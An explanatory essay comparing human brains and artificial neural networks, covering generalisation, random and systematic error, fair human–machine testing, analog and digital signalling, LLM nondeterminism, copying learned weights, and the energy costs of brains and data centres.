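# Human and machine intelligence compared: errors, energy, embodiment and learning from few examples

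## What is being compared, and how to compare it fairly

Human brains and artificial neural networks, the kind of computer program behind chatbots, translation software and face recognition, both learn from examples. Cognitive scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about how much of human learning such a program can capture. The question now matters in practice because AI systems pass many of the same exams as people. People can predict fairly well how a competent driver or nurse will act in a situation the exam didn't cover, because they have long experience with other people. Whether AI systems can be trusted in the same way depends on how the two learners differ in the way they store information and use energy, how much experience they need, what a body adds, and what mistakes they make.

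A brain consists largely of nerve cells, or neurons, that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. A genome directs its growth, and experience changes the synapses throughout life. Nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another, so the second person has to learn it again. But a child does not start from nothing. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) attribute people's ability to learn from little data to common-sense expectations about how objects and other people behave, which come from evolution, experience or both.

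An artificial neural network is a large piece of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers that determine how strongly each simple unit influences the next, and they hold what the network has learned. Engineers usually start with random weights, fit them to a large dataset and save the result as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the network on one computer or ten thousand, and every copy begins with identical weights.

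### Training, running and generalising

Training is the stage at which the weights change. To build an e-mail spam filter, engineers feed a network many thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. An algorithm compares the network's predictions with those labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch. After training, the e-mail provider's computers run each new message through the finished network to classify it, and the weights stay the same. Human learning has no such cut-off. A nurse, for example, keeps learning from patients long after her final examination.

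A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A phone keyboard makes the same sort of prediction when it suggests "help" or "time" after "Thank you for your", but an LLM has far more weights and is trained on far more text. The software running the LLM adds the chosen word, or fragment of a word, to the input and runs the prediction again, repeating this until it has produced a whole text, such as a letter.

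The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations from which a system learned. Someone who learned to drive in Los Angeles trained on a lot of motorway driving and almost no ice. Generalisation is behaviour on cases the system did not learn from. For this driver, an unfamiliar hire car is a mild test of generalisation, and a first icy road is a harder one. Ilievski and colleagues explain that the classical results of machine learning theory assume that new cases resemble the training cases, and that when they do not, theory offers no guarantees in the general case. A good score on familiar kinds of case therefore supports predictions about similar cases, but predictions about unfamiliar kinds need separate evidence.

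### Random and systematic error

Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kilograms steps on a bathroom scale five times, and it reads 69.2, 70.9, 70.1, 69.5 and 70.3. Each reading is off, but they scatter around the true weight and their average is correct. This scatter is random error, or variance. Another scale shows 72 every time. Its error is systematic, and statisticians call it bias, which here does not mean prejudice. Averaging more readings reduces random error but not bias. Most instruments have some of both, and a standard formula divides the total error between them, but you can't tell from a single reading which kind is present.

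The same goes for people and for LLMs. Software that runs an LLM usually leaves some chance in the choice of each word, so the same question can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released on 17 November 2026, show why repetition matters. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The other 37.5% includes any questions the model missed every time and any it got right on four attempts out of five. Those are very different failings, and the published figure doesn't separate them.

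### What leading systems can do

Lists of what machines cannot do go out of date quickly, even when the tasks are ones that people find easy. Handling objects was for decades a standard example of what robots do badly. In November 2026 PYMNTS, in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This does not establish general dexterity, because a production line is much more predictable than a kitchen. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Neither result is consistent with the view that machines only repeat what they have memorized.

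The abilities are still uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. The two abilities would seldom differ so much in a person, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring one from the other in a machine.

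### Who stands for each side

Anyone who compares a human with a model has to decide how much experience to count and what to treat as one unit. When a child learns a word after hearing it once, the relevant experience could be that one hearing, the years of listening before it, or those years plus the evolution of the species. For a model, the unit could be one answer, one running copy or every copy in use. The choice of unit matters when comparing errors, because every copy of a model shares the faults in its weights, while a radiologist's blind spot affects only her own patients.

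The result also depends on which humans take the test. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how people do on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles, by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It warns that the averages might have differed with other pay rules, tighter time limits or a broader sample. Asking whether any person can solve a given puzzle would set a different and probably more durable standard. Critics of AI may adopt the standard most flattering to humans without noticing. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", and in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he argues that it threatens comparisons of this kind because it measures the machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

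Sometimes a test's official answers differ from the answers most people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests of social, moral and everyday reasoning, where each question had one official answer. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly below chance. The answer key lists the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model with a perfect score on that test would be answering unlike most people. The researchers deliberately chose tests of subjective judgement, so the result does not carry over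 to mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong whatever people think.

Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level from human-like performance, which newspapers tend to confuse. A system is human-level if it matches people's accuracy, and human-like if it matches the pattern of their answers, including their errors and doubts. A pocket calculator is well past human level at long division but is not human-like at all.

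### Tests made for one party

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made the fullest case for fair testing in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion, under whatever constraints apply. For example, babies have poor control of their hands, so the fact that they drop their toys is a bad test of whether they know that things fall. A better test showed that they do know. When psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which an object floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised.

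Firestone complained that researchers extend this courtesy to babies and chimpanzees but rarely to machines. One of his examples concerns images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to answer "grey bars on a swirling background". Several researchers nonetheless took the networks' errors as proof that machine vision has little in common with human vision. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction by showing them each image and asking them to choose from some of the labels on the machine's list. People then chose the label the machine had chosen more often than chance would predict.

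That result removes some of the strangeness, though agreement above chance is a low standard. Choosing the best of several bad labels is also different from seeing a crossword. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) add, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that the choice of images and labels can strongly affect whether such a study finds similarity or difference.

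Firestone's recommended remedies include putting a machine's limits on people and putting human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the retina. Where neither makes sense, people and machines each need their own test materials. An earlier study had found that people recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when they abruptly fail, whereas networks decline gradually. The researchers concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had selected the crops from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected crops by testing the network instead, its performance dropped just as abruptly. People and the network still relied on different parts of the picture, so a difference remained, but it was smaller than first claimed.

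Other mismatches are harder to remove. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely without tiring, and that a driver scanning the road for pedestrians cannot set aside what she already knows about how they behave.

### When a failure is real

One objection to Firestone's distinction is that it can excuse anything, since a defender can always blame the test. Firestone replies that fair tests sometimes confirm a difference. For example, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, so that his vocal tract could not be the obstacle. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

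Firestone's example for machines was the relation "same or different". Kim, Ricci and Serre had trained nine convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one problem people needed six examples, but the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Ducklings can do tasks of this kind. Neither eyesight nor restricted labels could explain the gap, and Firestone concluded that these networks, like Nim, lacked the competence.

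The conclusion has not held up well. Funke and colleagues reached high accuracy on the same family of problems with a larger network that had first learned to sort photographs and then saw 28,000 training examples. They also objected to the count of six, because the people in the study already had a lifetime of experience of seeing. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues found that certain pretrained transformers, a newer type of network, applied the relation almost perfectly to kinds of image outside their training. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks that Kim's group had used. With ordinary training, most of their results were again no better than guessing. The researchers then changed only the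 training method, to meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights that does well on all the tasks together, while meta-learning looks for starting weights that a little practice can adapt to any one task. With meta-learning, the deepest network reached about 95% accuracy on most types of shape that it had not seen in training, though it did worse on three types and only somewhat better than chance on the hardest.

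Kim's networks probably did lack the relation after their training. The mistake was to infer that networks of the same design cannot acquire it, and Firestone himself had allowed that another test might overturn the verdict. Any statement about what "neural networks" cannot do should likewise be read as applying only to the particular network and training that were tested.

### When a success is hollow

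High scores need the same suspicion. Funke and colleagues trained a network to distinguish drawings with a closed outline from drawings where the outline has a gap. On new drawings of the same kind, it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with about 88% for people. The network could still handle curved outlines and extra corners, but when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance. People scored about 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

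The task did not require following a line all the way round, although it had looked as if it did. A second network, which could use only small patches of the picture, still scored close to 90%, apparently because many open outlines could be identified from the loose end of a short line. The first network seems not to have relied much on that clue, and nobody established what it did use. The altered drawings helped in predicting behaviour outside the training distribution, while the 99.95% score was almost no help on its own.

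### The same problem with language models

Firestone's examples come from vision and only partly cover chatbots. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without reference to knowledge, as a system's capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions. They describe a study in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' input, the models did as well as people or better. Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) suggests that awkward test formats lower the performance of weaker models most, much as they do with younger children. Millière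 and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method as fake because people do not use it. A general procedure for addition counts as competence even if people do not add that way, but a memorised table of sums does not.

In September 2026, results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how much test conditions can change a score. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles run by the ARC Prize foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, and this one lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With another setup, the Provider Adapter, the foundation recorded 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). On Millière and Rathkopf's definition, the higher score is the better guide to competence.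 It is also the more relevant score for someone who wants to know what a skilled stranger could do with the model. A company about to install the model in its own software would learn more from the model's score in that software, which neither test measured.

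## Analog and discrete processing in brains and computers

The differences in test scores described so far came mostly from how people set up the tests. Other differences come from how brains and computers physically handle signals. Processing is analog when it uses quantities that vary continuously, as a dimmer does when it sets a lamp to any brightness in its range. It is discrete, or digital, when it uses a fixed set of separate states, like the two positions of an ordinary light switch. Computers are digital, but a brain switches between analog and digital processing several times while handling a single signal, although people often call it analog.

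### One signal through a neuron

A neuron can receive signals from several hundred others. Chemicals from those neurons open tiny gates in its surface, called ion channels. Charged atoms flow through, slightly shifting the voltage across the neuron's membrane. Some inputs raise the voltage and others lower it. These analog shifts can be of any size, add together if they arrive within a few milliseconds of one another, and soon fade.

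When a neuron's total input crosses a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre, the axon. Below the threshold, the disturbance dies out. An input far above the threshold produces almost the same spike as one just above it, so the neuron converts a graded input into an all-or-nothing signal. The membrane regenerates the spike along the way, so it is as strong at the far end of the axon as at the start.

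When the spike reaches a synapse at the far end of the axon, it may release a packet of about 2,000 molecules of a chemical transmitter. Many small synapses release either one packet or none, and often none. The packet's contents and exact place of release vary, so identical spikes shift the next neuron's voltage, which is again a graded quantity, by different amounts.

Some cells, such as the light-sensitive cells of the eye and the hair cells of the inner ear, pass on a graded voltage instead of all-or-nothing spikes. Spikes themselves are discrete only in size, since they can occur at any moment.

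### Von Neumann's mixed system

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose 1945 design most computers still follow, called the nervous system "prima facie digital" in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), because a spike can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. A neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together performs the logical operation "and", while one that fires when either input arrives performs "or". Together with "not", these operations are enough to build every other logical operation.

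Von Neumann called the nervous system only "prima facie" digital because its behavior has several complications. Two inputs never arrive at exactly the same time, and there is no sharp limit on how far apart they can arrive and still add up. A neuron that has just fired needs an unusually strong input to fire again. Where inputs arrive may matter as well as how many there are, and some fibres in the optic nerve respond to changes in light rather than to its level. Von Neumann allowed that these complications might do nothing useful, but also that they might give the nervous system a partly analog, or "mixed", character.

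Later in the book, von Neumann argued that the brain uses a statistical notation, in which the frequency of spikes carries the meaning. This notation is less precise than a written number but tolerates errors better. Losing the first digit of 5,000 leaves zero, while losing one spike in a hundred changes the rate by 1%. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote the introduction to a later edition, and *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) observes that their summary gives the analog features more weight than von Neumann's own text does.

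Some of this disagreement is about what "analog" means. The philosopher Corey Maley argues that it need not mean continuous. On his account, a representation is analog if it increases along with the quantity it represents. If a shopkeeper drops a marble into a jar for each customer, the marbles are an analog representation of the number of customers, even though they come only in whole numbers. The numeral 212 is digital, because its meaning depends on which digit is in which place, and it takes up no more room on the page than 198. The word's history fits Maley's account fairly well. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Analog and Digital* reports that the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote of an "analogy machine" as early as 1930, about a decade before von Neumann and his colleagues were contrasting analog with digital.

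A rate of spikes is analog by Maley's definition, even though each spike is all-or-nothing. The engineers' definition is more useful for questions about noise and copying, because the answers depend on whether a signal can take any value or only certain ones.

### The same step in an artificial network

A unit in an artificial network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, and the weights are 0.8 and −0.1, the total is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The unit then applies a simple rule to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zero is then a kind of threshold, but the output above it is graded, so in this respect the artificial unit is less like a switch than a neuron is.

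Digital computers represent all data discretely. They store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 for an LLM, and round whatever doesn't fit. These are usually floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits whether the number is large or small. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but an LLM performs billions of such additions.

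The network's final output is a score for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. Like a neuron's firing, the choice is an all-or-nothing event that depends on graded quantities. A small rounding error has no effect when one token is far ahead, but if two are almost tied, it can change which one is picked and therefore the rest of the text.

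### How coarse the numbers can be

Many networks need fewer than 16 bits per number. Murmann (2020), an electrical engineer at Stanford, describes networks as inherently resilient to small computing errors when they are running, and reports that this allows numbers of four bits or fewer, which can represent at most 16 values. He adds that injecting noise during training can make a network more tolerant, presumably because weights that work only when exact then perform badly. Training usually needs more precise numbers, since a single adjustment to a weight can be smaller than the gap between neighbouring four-bit values.

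This tolerance for errors comes partly from adding up many terms. If 100 inputs carry the same signal, the total signal is 100 times as large, but independent random errors partly cancel, so their total is typically only about 10 times as large (the square root of 100). A neuron that sums hundreds of unreliable synapses benefits in the same way. Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel, so they grow as fast as the signal. The way a language model chooses tokens also helps. At temperature zero it picks the token with the highest score, so errors in the scores don't change the choice as long as the right token still scores highest.

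Von Neumann thought nobody knew where the brain's memory was, though one possibility he listed was that frequent use makes a connection easier to activate. Neuroscientists now think that the brain stores much of what it learns in the strength of its synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how precisely a rat's brain sets that strength. They searched electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. The two synapses have been exposed to the same signals, so they should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

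The researchers measured the size of synapses, which correlates closely with their strength. In 17 pairs of synapses from three rats, the sizes within a pair typically differed by a standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. Across all the synapses, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The researchers counted two strengths as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. This requires steps of about 17%, so 26 steps cover the 60-fold range. Specifying one of 26 strengths takes about 4.7 bits.

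The estimate of 26 synaptic strengths, or about 4.7 bits, is less certain than the decimal suggests. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 strengths and 4.5 bits. The sample was also small and came from one part of the brain. The researchers treat 26 as a minimum, because measurement errors would make synapses look less precise than they are. Synapse sizes vary smoothly and neighbouring levels overlap, so the 26 strengths are not fixed settings.

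A computer gets the same value every time it reads a stored weight, but a single spike reveals very little about a synapse, which may release no transmitter at all. The similarity between 4.7 bits and Murmann's four therefore does not show that evolution and engineering arrived at the same answer. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over for its size to be as precise as they observed. If each spike releases transmitter with probability p, the number is (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²). This gives 1,306 spikes at a release probability of 0.1, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second, and 145 spikes at a probability of 0.5. These are lower bounds, because release is only one of several sources of randomness.

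### What precision costs

Coarse numbers suit analog circuits because the resources needed for precision grow much faster than in digital circuits. Doubling the precision of a digital number takes one more bit, which means one more wire and some extra circuitry. In an analog circuit, a single voltage can hold the whole number, and doubling its precision means halving the random noise. By the square-root rule, that takes about four times as much averaging, and so about four times as much time, power or components. Ten extra bits of precision would take about a million times as much.

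Analog has the advantage at low precision because a few components can add two voltages directly, while a digital adder needs many switches. Sarpeshkar (2010), an electrical engineer writing for circuit designers, compares how the power and area needed rise with precision in the two kinds of system. His earlier paper, *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), applied the comparison to the brain. It concluded that the most efficient computation mixes the two forms and spreads the information over many wires, each carrying only a modest amount. He thought it likely that the brain works this way, and that this is an underrated reason for its low energy use. This efficiency argument shows that a mixed brain would make engineering sense, but not why brains evolved as they did.

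Analog signals also accumulate noise as they pass through many stages. In his foreword to von Neumann's book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil recalls copying music from one tape to another. Each copy added some hiss, and by the tenth generation there was little else left. A digital circuit avoids this by restoring the signal at each stage. If 1 volt means one and 0 volts means zero, a circuit that receives 0.93 volts sends on 1 volt. Noise doesn't build up as long as no single disturbance pushes the voltage past the halfway point. Repetition can reduce the errors caused by larger disturbances. If a line transmits each bit correctly 90% of the time, sending every bit three times and taking the majority raises the figure to 97.2%.

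In the brain, spikes restore the signal. A neuron can add its inputs using noisy voltages that take little energy, then send the result over a distance as a pulse of standard size. Engineers who build analog chips for neural networks also convert the signal back to fixed levels between stages, although each conversion uses energy. Restoration also discards whatever lay between the levels. An input just over the threshold and one well over it produce the same spike, and the difference is preserved only if the stronger input makes the neuron fire sooner or more often.

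### Running the same thing twice

A neuron that receives the same input twice responds slightly differently each time, partly because the surrounding circuits are never in exactly the same state again and partly because of noise. Much of this noise comes from heat, which makes ion channels open and close at random. A squid's giant axon, which can be a millimetre thick, has so many channels that the randomness averages out. Most of the fibres that connect neighbouring parts of the human cortex are only about 0.3 micrometres thick, and at or below that size, one channel opening by chance can set off a spike without any input. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless. Noise therefore limits how tightly a brain can pack its wiring, and the thinnest axons found in animals are about 0.1 micrometres thick.

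Spikes also arrive at slightly different times. In detailed simulations of a thin axon, every run had the same input and starting conditions, but random channel behaviour spread the arrival times over milliseconds after a short distance. At many synapses, random release and diffusion are enough to account for all the variation that physiologists measure. Some of this noise is useful because it can raise a signal that is slightly too weak above the threshold. Experiments on paddlefish, which find prey by sensing electric fields, have shown this effect in the animals' behaviour.

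A computer running the same program on the same input should give the same output, but in practice an LLM's answers can vary. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an LLM with openly available weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

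When the researchers ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one of the graphics chips that run LLMs, the results matched to the last bit. The routines that an LLM uses to produce text are repeatable in the same way. These findings contradict the popular explanation that LLM output varies because the chip's many processors, working at the same time, finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order.

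The answers varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch, and for speed, its software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. As with 1,000, 4 and 4, adding in a different order gives a slightly different total, and occasionally this changes which of two closely matched tokens ranks first. The server would give the same answers if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but a user cannot see or control the other requests in the set.

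Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the method and reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

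Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so only the wording differed in that example. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found larger effects in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. An early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain and affect accuracy. The number and version of the graphics chips also affected the results. Testing a model once at temperature zero therefore doesn't remove the random part of its error, and the same test may give a different result on another company's servers.

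Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower software, but nobody can do the same for a person, because it would mean returning the brain to its exact earlier state and stopping the random motion of its molecules.

### Copying what a system has learned

Digital storage also makes exact copying possible. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a digital model immortal because its weights can run on any suitable machine after the first one has broken. He contrasts this with a possible kind of low-power analog computer that learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. Engineers normally consider such quirks a nuisance. Analog circuits can save energy, but *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling* (2019) lists noise and mismatch between devices as drawbacks. Settings learned for the quirks of one chip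 would work badly on another, so the knowledge would be lost with the chip. Hinton calls such computation mortal and thinks the brain computes this way.

A mortal system can still pass on what it has learned if a younger system imitates its outputs, a method Hinton describes as slow and painful. Digital copies can share what they learn much faster. Thousands of them can start with identical weights, each learn from different data, and then average their changes. If training on one copy's data would raise a certain weight by 0.02 and training on another's would raise it by 0.04, both copies raise it by 0.03, and each gains something from data it never processed. This works because the weight has the same role in both copies. Two people's brains can't share learning this way because their synapses don't match up one to one.

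Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. His claim is about how much they learn, and is little evidence of how well they use it. The pooling also happens during training, so a copy that answers a lawyer's questions normally adds nothing to what the copy answering a plumber's questions knows.

On the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, argued that mortal knowledge is harder to copy than digital knowledge, but not impossible. Engineers could scan an analog chip with the sort of equipment they use to examine ordinary processors, and a second AI system could learn to translate the scan into settings for a different chip. The copy would be inexact because the original had adapted to its own faults. Training the copy to imitate the original would then correct some of the differences, and the result would probably be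 closer than imitation alone could achieve. The proposal has no experimental support, but it weakens Hinton's claim that mortal knowledge cannot be copied. A milder contrast remains, since a digital model can be copied exactly with very few resources, while copying an analog one would be approximate and take many more.

A commenter on the same post doubted that anyone would want the analog chip unless it was several orders of magnitude cheaper to run, since a model that engineers can duplicate is worth so much more. The post's author largely agreed about the trade-off and thought most of the savings would come from computing in the same place as the memory, which doesn't require giving up the ability to copy a model exactly.

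The work of Bartol and colleagues gives some idea of what reading out a brain would involve. They could estimate the strength of synapses from their size in images, but they had to cut the tissue into very thin slices to get those images. Their fully reconstructed block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses, while a human brain has many trillions.

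## Energy use

An adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, while one of the graphics chips that train large AI models can draw 700. Watts measure how fast something uses energy, so the total energy a job takes also depends on how long it lasts. A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour and a third of a watt-hour in a minute. People often cite power figures like these to show that brains are far more efficient than computers, but that comparison also requires knowing how long each takes to do the job.

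### Where the brain's 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. In early childhood it can use up to half. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. Neurons use much of this ATP to pump charged atoms back across their membranes after each signal.

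*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how rodّents' grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's synapses, divides its signalling energy. The estimate is based on the number of charged atoms that cross the membrane at each step and the ATP needed to pump them back. It attributes 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the transmitter's effects on receiving neurons, and 13% to holding the membrane at its resting voltage.

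The figure for spikes was too high because it relied on old measurements of the squid's giant axon, which lets in about four times as much sodium as a spike needs. Later measurements showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only about 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) repeated the calculation in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, and the share for spikes fell to 21% while the share for receiving neurons rose to 50%.

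These percentages leave out the energy used to maintain the cells. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half of the brain's energy is used directly to process information. In slices of young rats' brains, they found that rebuilding the cells' internal scaffolding and making fats were among the largest other uses of energy.

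Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the brain's 20 W power budget by function. Communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does when it carries signals from the eye to the brain (Balasubramanian, 2021, *Brain power*). Computation turns inputs into a new output, as a neuron does when it adds up its inputs. Levy and Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 W and communication 3.5 W. The rest goes to other parts of the brain, to upkeep, and to heat that cells lose when they make ATP.

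The ratio of 35 depends on how one defines computation. The 0.1 W is also far above the minimum that physics allows. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times as much energy as that minimum.

Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain uses only about 5% more power, or roughly 1 W, when working on a task than when resting. A person doing a tax return therefore uses only slightly more brain energy than she would looking out of the window.

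### Where a data centre's energy goes

For each token an LLM writes, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights stored in two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per token. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that this reading, rather than the arithmetic, limits the speed of text generation.

Moving numbers also takes much more energy than calculating with them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The ratio for a whole data centre is far lower, because a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many people's requests. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that serving more requests together can cut the energy per token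 by a factor of three to five.

Brains and computers both use a lot of energy to move information. A computer has to move stored knowledge to its processor repeatedly, while a brain stores knowledge in the synapses that use it, so its communication energy goes to sending signals.

AI chips account for only part of the energy a data centre uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and ordinary processors and their memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. The total excludes training, outside networks and the user's own phone or laptop. When the researchers counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data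 centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

### Has AI caught up per question?

A brain running at 20 W uses 0.24 Wh in about 43 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, which a brain would use in about 61 seconds. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he didn't explain how OpenAI had measured this figure.

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman said that it also takes a lot of energy to "train a human", including about 20 years of food. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a grown person use to answer the same question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

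Suppose someone types a 300-word answer at 30 words a minute. Her brain uses 3.3 Wh in those ten minutes, about ten times Altman's figure and 14 times Google's. Her whole body uses about 19 Wh, based on a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, which corresponds to about 116 W according to Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*. By this comparison, Altman is right about short written answers, provided the model's answer is as good as hers.

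But she would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. The extra effort of thinking takes about 1 W, or 0.17 Wh over ten minutes, which is less than either figure for AI. Her computer may use more energy than her brain. Balasubramanian notes that the computer he was writing on needed 80 W, or 13 Wh over ten minutes. Anyone who reads a chatbot's answer needs a device too, though usually for less time.

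Altman's critics objected to the comparison itself as well as to his arithmetic. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reported that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. People don't eat in order to answer questions, so his objection would stand even if all the energy figures favoured AI.

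Altman also included the energy used during human evolution in his total for human intelligence. This is hard to defend, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote. If the total for human intelligence includes the food our ancestors ate, the total for ChatGPT should include it too.

### Counting the training

A brain running at 20 W uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in twenty years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of chip time. At 700 W per chip, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, as much as 6,000 brains use in twenty years. An adult's whole body uses 116 W, so the same energy would support only about 1,000 people for that time.

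The estimate for Llama is rough. It assumes the chips always draw their full 700 W, which they don't, but it leaves out cooling, the rest of the servers and any experiments before the final run.

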